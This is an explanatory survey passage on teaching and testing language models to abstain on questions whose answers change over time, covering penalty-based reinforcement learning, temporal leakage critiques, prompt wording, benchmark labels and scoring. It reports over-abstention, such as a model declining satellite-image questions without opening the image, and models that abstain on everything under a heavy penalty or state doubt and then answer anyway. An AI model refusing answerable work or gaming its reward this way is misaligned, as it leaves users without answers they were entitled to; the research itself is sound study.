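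The main weakness for a model in real use is that every example has the same cutoff. A model could learn to decline any question that mentions 2036 or a later year, without comparing the date with anything. The unfamiliar events also have invented names, which are easy to recognize as unknown. The training rejects an outdated answer only when it has also taught the model the new one, so it doesn't teach the model to doubt an old answer when it has no replacement.

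### What happens when the penalty changes

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) uses the scoring rule from earlier (1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, −k for a wrong one) as the reward in reinforcement learning, a method called Reinforced Hesitation.

They first trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 10% of easy puzzles and 60% of hard ones, and errors fell below 2%. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

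The model with a penalty of 10 also came close to declining every puzzle. It declined 97% of the easy ones after 80 training steps, but only 10% by step 300. The early abstention probably occurred because a model makes many mistakes at the start of training, so under a heavy penalty it scores best by abstaining. If it stops attempting puzzles altogether, training can no longer reward it for solving the ones it has become good at. A developer who wants a high penalty might therefore do better to raise it gradually.

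They also trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition maths problems. The table shows three versions' total points for 100 problems when a wrong answer loses 1 point and when it loses 10.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Points if an error loses 1 | Points if an error loses 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | about 60 | about 35 |

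A penalty of 1 for wrong answers nearly halved the errors and lost one right answer in 100. Raising it to 10 removed another 3 or 4 errors but lost about 25 right answers, which is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful. Training one model to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt would be more convenient, but Mohamadi and colleagues found that such a model changed its behavior only slightly. Stated confidence targets worked better for He and colleagues.

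The answer key for time-dependent questions has to come from after the model's training cutoff. If a developer uses a key from June 2026, naming Anna Berg earns 1 point every time, so training makes the model more confident in that answer. With a key from December 2027 and a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, naming a leader every time loses points on average. The model would do better to always abstain, and better still to answer only for offices whose holders seldom change.

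The three possible scores also don't account for answers that include a date. "In June 2026 it was Anna Berg" is more useful than "I don't know", but a program that checks for the current name would mark it wrong. A developer could give dated answers a small positive score, lower than the score for a correct current name.

### Rewarding better and shorter reasoning

Reinforcement learning on maths can weaken a model's willingness to abstain, because it rewards attempted answers but not abstentions. Li and colleagues try to prevent this with an extra training stage in which the model reads two solutions to the same problem and judges whether one is more trustworthy, both are good or both are bad. A larger model labelled the 70,352 training examples. It judged each comparison eight times, and the researchers kept only those where at least five judgements agreed.

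At 14 billion parameters, this method averaged 69.4% on maths and had an F1 score of 66.4 for abstention, compared with 67.2% and 60.8 for ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In a three-billion-parameter Llama model, it also reduced the drop in abstention F1 during reinforcement learning on maths from 14.9 points to 4.9. Ordinary training lowered F1 by only 1 to 3 points in the larger Qwen models, so there was less of a drop to prevent. At four billion parameters, the method had a lower F1 than simply fine-tuning on a similar number of maths solutions (64.5 against 67.0).

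Li and colleagues also tested the four-billion-parameter model on questions with conflicting documents, which it had not trained on. When some documents were outdated, it averaged 61.5%, compared with 57.3% after ordinary training. When the sources disagreed and it should have abstained, it did so 35.1% of the time, less often than before any training (42.1%). So comparing solutions seems to help a model choose between old and new evidence more than it helps it abstain.

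Long reasoning can also interfere with abstention. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to write more when a question is unanswerable, whereas people spend about the same time on answerable and unanswerable questions. The models typically detected missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, so the researchers added a penalty for reasoning past that point. In several models with four or eight billion parameters, the penalty improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened reasoning by 44%, with little effect on answerable questions.

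Most of the examples are problems with a missing piece, such as a school maths question without one of its numbers. More thought can't supply that number, but it can improve an answer about who is prime minister. After noticing that its training data ends in June 2026, a model still has to recall that an election was due in March 2027 and consider who might have won. Rewarding the model for stopping early could teach it to skip this reasoning and just answer "I don't know".

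### Answering as of an earlier date

Sometimes a user wants a model to ignore things it knows. For example, a researcher testing an investment strategy on data from 2015 needs forecasts that don't use anything from 2016. This is the reverse of the prime minister problem, where the model lacks the later information. The two skills are connected because if a model could faithfully answer as of June 2023, a developer could simulate an earlier cutoff and check the answers against what happened next.

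*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines leakage as the use of knowledge from after a cutoff date. If a user asks for a description of Twitter as of May 2015, an answer that mentions Elon Musk's 2022 purchase contains leakage. The paper's method, Temporal Critique Fine-Tuning, trains a model to criticize answers. Given a question, a cutoff and a proposed answer, the model learns to explain which parts of the answer come from after the cutoff, then give a verdict. GPT-5.4 wrote the training critiques. In the test, the model answers questions without writing a critique first.

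In one test, models had to give the exact date of an event, with a cutoff 1, 14 or 30 days before it. In the other, they had to write factual claims about a topic in the style of Wikipedia. The table shows the leakage rates. For the second test, the rate is the share of claims that relied on later information.

| Method | Dates, 7B model | Dates, 14B model | Claims, 7B model | Claims, 14B model |
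|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff stated in the prompt | 76.8% | 69.8% | 21.8% | 23.3% |
| Examples added to the prompt | 21.8% | 19.2% | 26.8% | 30.9% |
| Model checks its own answer | 29.5% | 15.2% | 22.0% | 20.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.5% | 20.8% | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| Temporal critique | 0.8% | 5.8% | 14.0% | 11.8% |

The researchers report that leakage fell by an average of about 42 and 38 percentage points in the two Qwen models. These averages combine very different results. In the smaller model, leakage fell by 76 points for dates but only about 8 for claims.

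The result for dates is also less impressive than it looks, because the cutoff always came before the event and the prompt allowed "I don't know". A model that always gave this reply would have scored a perfect 0%. The second test is better evidence because it also measured accuracy. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 61.7% to 66.2%, so it didn't reduce leakage just by writing less useful text.

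#### Validity as a relation between an answer and a date

Ding and colleagues argue that whether an answer is valid depends on the cutoff date. "Elon Musk acquired Twitter" is acceptable with a 2023 cutoff but not with a 2020 cutoff, though the facts are the same. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only acceptable answers, so the model never learns to recognize answers that violate the cutoff.

One experiment supports the importance of dates. When the researchers used critiques that checked only whether claims were true, leakage in the second test rose back to 22.0% and accuracy fell to 61.8%, almost exactly where the smaller model had started. But they go too far in claiming that no amount of imitation could teach the relation. Their fine-tuning examples included the cutoff, and imitation alone removed 41 of the 76 points of leakage for dates in the smaller model and 49 of 64 in the larger one. A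 fine-tuning set that repeated each question with cutoffs before and after the event might do better.

An abstention label is also incomplete without a training cutoff, because "I don't know" can be the right reply to a question about the March 2027 election for one model but wrong for its successor.

The training method is harder to adapt, because an outdated answer would pass a temporal critique. Anna Berg was prime minister in June 2026, so her name doesn't violate a June 2026 cutoff. The critique would have to check whether the answer could have changed between the cutoff and the current date. Ding and colleagues didn't test this, but a developer could build such critiques from the stored dates used for the labels.

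### Can a prompt do the same job?

Prompting is cheaper than training, and a prompt is easier to update when the cutoff changes. In the test about dates, adding a few examples to the prompt reduced leakage more than supervised fine-tuning did in both models. But adding examples increased leakage in the test about claims, so a developer can't assume that a prompt that works for short answers will work for longer ones.

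Ding and colleagues found less leakage with the instruction "Use only information available before" a date than with "Assume today is" that date, and less when the instruction came before the question. Anthropic's instruction to answer like an informed person from June 2026 is closer to the "Assume today is" wording, but a model whose actual cutoff is June 2026 has little later knowledge to leak.

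*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports better results when the model writes two short sentences before answering, one restating its cutoff and the other recalling relevant facts with their years. On questions that required working out what would have followed if later events were unknown, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%. Asking it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up the events the model was supposed to ignore.

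Prompts are less effective at making models weigh the penalty for errors. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that a wrong answer would lose up to 100 points. The models typically still abstained less than 1% of the time, with error rates above 10%. Explicit permission to abstain seems to help more. It raised the 14-billion-parameter model's F1 from 60.8 to 64.7 after ordinary training, and from 66.4 to 73.4 after the training on pairs of solutions. But prompts can also make models abstain too often. When Zhou and colleagues added examples of unanswerable questions to the prompt, a small Qwen model declined more answerable questions as well as more unanswerable ones.

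Combining training and prompting is probably best. Training can teach a model how to use a cutoff date and a current date, and the prompt can supply both. This would also reduce the harm from outdated training examples, since the model would rely on the dates in the prompt.

### New events and new cutoffs

Some of these skills transfer to new questions. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on one set of medical questions and found the same trade-off between errors and abstentions on another. But transfer can also fail badly. Before training on TimeQA, the small Qwen model correctly declined 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a reading test, though it was too cautious and also declined over 1,000 answerable ones. After reinforcement learning on the easy TimeQA questions, it declined only 11 of the unanswerable ones.

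The best evidence on new events is the test by Zheng and colleagues, where abstention improved in two models and got worse in the third. The test used only invented events and the same stated cutoff as in training.

There is even less evidence about new cutoffs. Ding and colleagues trained models on one wording of the cutoff and tested them on another. Leakage stayed below 5% for dates and between 16% and 19% for claims, so the method works with unfamiliar phrasing. However, the gaps between cutoff and event were the same in training and testing.

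Asai and colleagues varied the gap between the cutoff and the event from zero to nine years, using 900 historical events. With both extra sentences in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded about 89% to 91% of the time at every distance, compared with 67% to 75% with a plain instruction. But they used only prompts, not training. The questions asked whether an event had ever occurred, and the right answer was "No" under every cutoff, so a model that always answered "No" would have scored 100%.

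A better training set would put the same event before the cutoff in one example and after it in another. Zheng and colleagues can change the dates of their invented events automatically, for example moving a hurricane from 2030 to 2043, though they designed this to keep the collection usable for newer models. If the cutoffs also varied between examples, a model couldn't succeed by memorizing a year or by always abstaining. The developer could also keep some cutoffs out of training to test whether the skill transfers.

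## Testing whether a model abstains when it should

When a user asks about the present, a model can make two opposite mistakes. It can name Anna Berg as prime minister months after Jonas Lind replaced her, or refuse to name a leader who is still in office. If a test checks for only one of these mistakes, a model can pass by always making the other.

The usual precaution is a balanced set of questions. hamel.dev's *How do we evaluate a model's ability to express uncertainty* (2025), a guide for developers, recommends roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. A model passes only if it answers the answerable ones and declines the rest. Questions that depend on time need more than these two groups.

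### Choosing the questions

Suppose a tester examines a model with a June 2026 cutoff in December 2027. The test needs four kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Example | Good reply without search | Good reply with search | Bad habit it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged fact | Who is president of the country next door? (The same person since 2025) | The name, with a date | The same name | Refusing everything |
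| Changed fact | Who is prime minister? | "In June 2026 it was Anna Berg, but an election was due in March 2027." | Jonas Lind | Answering everything from memory |
| Real event after the cutoff | Why did the finance minister resign in May 2027? | The training data ends too early to show whether this happened | The reason for the resignation | Denying anything unfamiliar |
| Invented event | Why did the health minister resign in May 2027? | The same reply as for the finance minister | There is no sign of a resignation | Believing anything a user says |

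The test should include invented events, because without them a model that accepts every user's claims would score as well as one that checks them. As in a training set, the unchanged facts should include some permanent ones, such as the chemical symbol for gold.

Without search, the model can't tell the finance minister's real resignation from the health minister's invented one, so it should be equally cautious about both. If it is consistently more sceptical about invented events, either some later news got into its training text or the invented events are less plausible than the real ones. Once the model can search, it should answer differently about the real and invented events.

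A model can't know whether a leader has left office since its training data ended. Suppose it names the leaders of two countries with equal care, giving the date of its information each time, and only one country has since changed its leader. Marking one answer right and the other wrong would mostly reward luck. Comparing groups of questions is fairer. A good model warns that its answer may be out of date more often for offices that change hands every two years than for those that change every ten, and more often when an election fell between the end of its training data and the question.

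A tester can invent a matching event by changing one detail of a real one, such as which minister resigned, and keeping the country, month and wording. Someone then has to check that the invented event didn't happen. For *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (2025), researchers had GPT-5.1 make up experts and technical claims, and confirmed by hand and with Google Scholar that none existed. For news events, someone has to search news archives before every run, because the minister in the invented event may have resigned since the last check.

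*PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models treat concepts that don't exist much as they treat rare real ones, which is some evidence that invented items are informative. This may not carry over to news, because a government minister isn't a rare concept.

The tester should also remove questions where an outdated answer happens to be correct. Nicolaysen (2026), in *norregel*, tested models on 880 questions about amounts, percentages and age limits in Norwegian law. In 219 of them the previous value matched the correct one, so nobody could tell an outdated answer from a current one. Models can also guess correctly, and even after Pęzik and colleagues had screened their news questions by hand, one model got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff.

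Each question then goes to the model four times, with and without a stated date and with and without search. With 200 questions of each kind, that makes 3,200 replies. Fewer questions would make small differences hard to detect. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 194 questions three times in each of two versions, and the margin of error on the difference between versions was still about five percentage points for the models that abstained most.

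### New labels for every model and month

Test labels expire as training labels do, and they also depend on the month of the test. For a model with a June 2026 cutoff, the question about the prime minister belongs with the unchanged facts in a January 2027 test and with the changed facts in a December 2027 test, because Lind took office in April 2027. The tester can again generate the labels from stored dates before each run.

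*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) presents a test designed to be updated. It has 1,827 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024 and 1,802 about events from November 2024 to April 2026. As newer models come out, questions move from the "after the cutoff" group to the "before the cutoff" group. Lai and Huang recommend rerunning the old questions, adding newer ones, and reporting the two sets separately, since the newer questions may be harder.

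Comparing an event's date with a model's cutoff doesn't show whether the model can answer a question about the event, so Lai and Huang first asked each model every question without any document. On 1,825 questions about events before both models' cutoffs, GPT-5.1 answered 1,422 correctly and DeepSeek-V3 answered 749. A tester who relied on the declared cutoff would count DeepSeek-V3 as over-abstaining if it declined any of the other 1,076, although declining would be the honest response.

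A tester may also unknowingly choose events that are in the model's training data. For *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), researchers needed events absent from GPT-4o-mini's training data. They checked 20 and dropped 12 because the model reported reliable knowledge of them.

That check relied on the model's own reports, which can be badly wrong. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions about past US inflation, share prices and interest rates. GPT-5 answered 76% correctly but said it knew the answers to only 38%. When it said it didn't know, it still picked the right answer 61% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing. Making a model choose an answer is therefore a better test of what it knows than asking whether it knows.

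### Testing with search

Live search results change from day to day, so a test that uses them will be slightly different when repeated a week later. Saved pages keep the test the same. Lai and Huang wrote three short passages for each question: one supporting the right answer, one supporting a false answer, and one that didn't contain the answer.

When given the false passage, GPT-5.1 gave the false answer 42.7% of the time for events before its cutoff and 92.0% of the time for events after it. With the true passage, it was right about the later events 86.9% of the time. It usually repeated what the passage said about later events, whether true or false, so a test with only accurate pages would have given it a high score and missed this flaw. The test set should also include outdated pages, such as one from February 2027 that names Berg.

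The instructions for using the pages also matter. Lai and Huang told models to check whether a passage was reliable, then either answer from it or abstain, and to give the passage priority over their own memory. On the earlier events, these instructions raised o4-mini's rate of false answers from 33.9% to 87.0%. A further experiment on later events suggests that the harm came from giving the passage priority rather than from checking its reliability.

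Giving a model saved pages doesn't test whether it decides to search, which ChatGPT failed to do on the morning of Maduro's capture. Some runs therefore need a live search tool that the model can choose whether to use.

### The date in the prompt

A chat template is code that turns a conversation into the text a model reads. The templates of several open models insert the current date automatically, so these models receive a date even when nobody chose to provide one.

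In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) measured the effect of changing only the date. They gave six open models 96 questions from each of four standard tests, on general knowledge, school maths, programming and following instructions. When one plausible date from 2024 to 2026 was replaced with another, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. The highest figure for any one model on any one test was 23.7%.

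Most of this did not show in the total scores because gains and losses cancelled out. Accuracy changed by a median of only 2.3 percentage points. In a set of 96 questions, that corresponds to the total changing by about two, even though roughly six answers switched.

Moving the date by one day switched 4.3% of items. Changing the batch size (the number of questions processed together) switched about as many. Unlike the batch size, the date changes daily without anyone changing it. None of the eleven evaluation tools that Zahran and colleagues examined fixed the date by default, and none of 16 published papers using models with such templates stated the date.

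The correct answers to these questions didn't depend on the date, so the switches were noise. In a test of abstention, the date should affect whether the model answers. For example, a model with a June 2026 cutoff should name Berg more readily in August 2026 than in December 2027. A tester can separate this effect from the noise as follows.

1. Set the date explicitly and save the full text the model receives. For runs without a date, check that the template hasn't added one. Some templates insert a date only when the tester supplies no system prompt, so leaving the prompt empty can have the opposite of the intended effect.
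2. Use an answer key for the date in the prompt. If the prompt gives 1 December 2027, the right answers are those for that day, even if the run takes place a week later.
3. Repeat the questions with dates one month, six months and eighteen months after the cutoff. Warnings should become more common for prime ministers and stay rare for the symbol for gold.
4. Around each of these dates, try a few neighbouring days. If the abstention rate differs by four points between 1 and 2 December, a four-point difference between June and December means little.
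5. Stick to dates on which people might use the model. Zahran and colleagues also searched for the most damaging dates, and one in the year 3846 cost Llama 3.1 8B 36.5 percentage points of accuracy on general knowledge. The Llama models often refused to answer and questioned the date, but no user will meet that problem.

Testers should keep results from prompts with and without a date separate, because a date can change how often a model claims to know an outcome without changing its accuracy. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as of a past date, the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed. A tester who counted only those claims would wrongly conclude that GPT-5 no longer had the information.

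### How one score misleads

In this invented example, three models each respond to the same 100 questions with either a plain answer or "I don't know". They should answer 60 of the questions and abstain on the other 40.

| | Always answers | Always refuses | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should answer: right | 54 | 0 | 51 |
| Should answer: wrong | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Should answer: abstained | 0 | 60 | 6 |
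| Should abstain: answered | 40 | 0 | 8 |
| Should abstain: abstained | 0 | 40 | 32 |
| Abstention precision | undefined | 40% | 84% |
| Abstention recall | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Coverage | 100% | 0% | 62% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 54% | undefined | 82% |

Abstention precision is the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate, which is 32 out of 38 for the discriminating model. Abstention recall is the share of questions calling for abstention where the model abstained, which is 32 out of 40 for the same model.

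The model that always answers ranks highest if a developer counts only right answers, with 54 against 51, while the model that always refuses ranks highest on abstention recall. Accuracy on answered questions can also mislead when used alone, because a model could score 100% by answering two easy questions and declining the other 98.

F1 combines precision and recall. The discriminating model scores 82% and the model that always refuses scores 57%, but these scores depend on the mix of questions. If 90 of the 100 questions called for abstention and the models behaved as before, the model that always refuses would score 95% and the discriminating model 88%.

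Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, use a score that avoids this problem:

score = accuracy × max(0, recall − false abstention)

Accuracy here is the share of answerable questions the model gets right, and false abstention is the share it declines. The discriminating model scores 0.85 × (0.80 − 0.10), or about 0.60, and the other two score zero. Changing the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions doesn't change the score, because each part of the formula uses only one group. The score can't show whether a model lacks knowledge or abstains too often, so the separate figures should be reported with it.

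The name of a measure can also mislead. Wilcox and colleagues define recall as appropriate abstentions divided by the sum of appropriate abstentions and all wrong answers. By that definition, the discriminating model's recall is 32 out of 43, or 74%, instead of 80%.

### Marking dated answers and hedges

Most real replies fall somewhere between an answer and an abstention. For example, if Lind is now prime minister, a reply that names Berg as of a stated date should get more credit than a wrong answer but less than "Jonas Lind".

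It helps to mark separately whether the reply is true as stated and whether it commits to someone as the current prime minister.

| Reply in December 2027 | True as stated? | Commits to Berg now? | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's Anna Berg." | No | Yes | Stale answer |
| "As of December 2027, it's Anna Berg." | No | Yes | Stale answer with a false date |
| "I may be out of date, but the prime minister is Anna Berg." | No | Yes, with a warning | Hedged stale answer |
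| "I think it's still Anna Berg." | No | Yes, weakly | Hedged stale answer |
| "In June 2026 it was Anna Berg." | Yes | Not in words | Dated answer |
| "In June 2026 it was Anna Berg, but there was an election due in March 2027." | Yes | No | Dated answer with a reason to check |
| "I don't know." | Yes | No | Abstention |

An answer that commits to a claim isn't an abstention, even when it's hedged. If Anna Berg has left office, "I think it's still Anna Berg" gives the user the wrong name. It deserves a smaller penalty than "It's Anna Berg", but not full credit for caution. If the model gives a probability, the tester can use the squared error as the penalty. A 45% chance that Berg is still in office gets a penalty of 0.45², or about 0.20, while a flat "It's Anna Berg", treated as 100%, gets a penalty of 1.

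If a reply's wording leaves it unclear whether the model abstained, the tester could show it to people and ask which name they would print on an invitation, or whether they would check first. If most would print "Anna Berg", the reply in practice gives her name as the answer, however it is phrased.

Existing tests classify answers differently. Ahmed and colleagues had an automatic judge sort replies into timely, superseded and unclear. Nicolaysen's program compares each number with the history of the legal rule and marks it correct, outdated or wrong. It puts refusals in a fourth class, together with answers it can't read. That class held 94% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers, and the percentage alone doesn't show whether the model was being cautious or ignoring the required format.

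Whether the judge counts a right answer with a caveat as an abstention can change a model's results considerably. Suppose 20 of the discriminating model's 51 right answers include a date and a caveat. If the judge counts those 20 as abstentions, coverage drops from 62% to 42% and abstention precision from 84% to 55%, even though all 20 gave the user the right name.

### AbstentionBench in 2025

*AbstentionBench* uses that stricter rule. It instructs its automatic judge to count an approximate answer with a disclaimer about the knowledge cutoff as an abstention. Researchers at Meta tested 20 models on the collection, which they released in June 2025. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Besides outdated questions, questions with unknown answers and questions with false premises, it covers subjective questions and those with missing context or unclear intent.

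To find stale questions, the researchers compared two versions of FreshQA, from 28 October and 18 December 2024. If an answer had changed between them, the right response was to abstain. They used the same two versions for every model and chose the dates to suit the model with the latest cutoff.

That creates a problem for older models such as Llama 3.1, which has a cutoff of December 2023. If an office changed hands in March 2024, both versions of FreshQA give the new name, so the question is labeled as one Llama should answer, even though it can't answer correctly. A careful reply then counts as over-abstention.

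The table gives averages across all the datasets for some of the models.

| Model | Accuracy when it answered | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, built from Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, built from Qwen2.5 32B | 80% | 43% |
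| OpenAI o1 | 80% | 66% |

Making Llama 50 times larger had almost no effect on recall. Training models to reason step by step lowered recall by 20 percentage points in one pair of models and 28 in the other, which gives the reported average drop of 24%. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working on a problem and then gave a definite answer anyway. But o1 also reasons before answering, and its recall was as good as Llama's, so the drop may come from particular training methods.

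On the FreshQA questions, models with higher accuracy tended to be worse at abstaining. Perhaps a model that has memorized more facts has also memorized more outdated ones, and is no better at recognizing that these may be outdated. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved abstention recall, with little loss of precision.

The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether each reply was an abstention. They labelled 300 replies by hand, used half to refine the judge and tested it on the rest, where it agreed with the human labels 88% of the time. It detected 83% of the real abstentions, so a model that abstained every time it should might still appear to have a recall of only about 83%. The judge's prompt also included the label for whether abstention was appropriate, which could have influenced its verdicts. It would be fairer to include only the question, the reply and the dated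 facts.

### What tests of newer models show

Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench FreshQA*, a page that collects published results, lists three newer commercial models as of May 2026.

| Model | Abstention recall | Abstention precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.4% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.7% | 76.9% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 19.6% | 100% | 81.8% |

Again, the more accurate the model, the less it abstained. But the labels may have been out of date, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 have reported cutoffs of around January 2025, after the second version of FreshQA. If the testers kept the 2024 labels, Gemini 3 may have learned the new answers in training, and it would have been right to give them. Testers could easily make this mistake, because the public copy of *AbstentionBench* in Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made tests, comes with two default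 versions of FreshQA.

Most other tests of recent models concern missing information rather than the passage of time. Wilcox and colleagues gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with "I abstain from answering" as an option. The questions came in two versions, one with the right answer among the choices and one with a wrong answer in its place.

| Model | Abstained, right answer available | Abstained, right answer removed |
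|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Across the eight models, removing the right answer from the choices raised abstention by only 5 points on average. The models differed far more in how cautious they were overall than in how well they noticed that no choice was right. The published figures imply that when the right answer was available, about 92% of the answers Astra gave were right, compared with about 58% for Sol, which was less cautious. Sol still got more questions right in total because it hardly ever declined to answer. Programs wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic expert reviewed them, so some of the answers marked as right may be wrong.

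*EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images, also found over-abstention. GPT-6 Astra replied "insufficient evidence" in 38.8% of runs on questions about recognizing changes in the land, mostly without opening an image. It declined 25 of these questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of the 25 correctly every time. The main complaint in 2025 was that models answered too often, but by late 2026 some leading models were declining to answer questions that others could answer.

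The evidence on whether reasoning helps models abstain has become more mixed. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which covers instructions to robots, more reasoning effort made models in the GPT-5.4 family abstain less, while model size again had little effect. Pramono and colleagues tested models on videos in which the outcome was sometimes hidden. Reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's abstention recall by 4 to 13 points but lowered recall in a Qwen model. Permission to abstain made a larger difference. When the prompt told Gemini 3.1 Pro to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, recall rose from 30% to 83%, and false abstentions only from 1.5% to 4.2%. Testers should therefore run the questions with and without such an instruction, because most users won't include one.

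Rankings of factual knowledge also depend on the measure. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a quiz that penalizes wrong guesses. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads this quiz with a score of 67, having answered 79% of questions correctly. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, the model got about 12% wrong and declined about 9%, so it guessed on more than half of the questions it couldn't answer. But Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, which is how often a model guesses wrongly when it should have declined.

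Nicolaysen's test of Norwegian law deals directly with facts that change. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the correct value in 46.7% of cases, an outdated value in 6.5% and some other wrong answer in 46.4%. Most of those other wrong answers were numbers that didn't appear in the rule's recorded history. The model almost never declined to answer, but the questions asked for a value on the last line and didn't offer abstention as an option.

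In a second run with eight models, Nicolaysen compared values that took effect before and after each model's cutoff. Outdated answers were 17.8 percentage points more common for the later values. This counts any earlier value as outdated, so a model has ten ways to give an outdated answer about a rule with ten earlier values. When Nicolaysen counted only the most recent different value as outdated, the difference shrank to 3.9 points, which could be due to chance.
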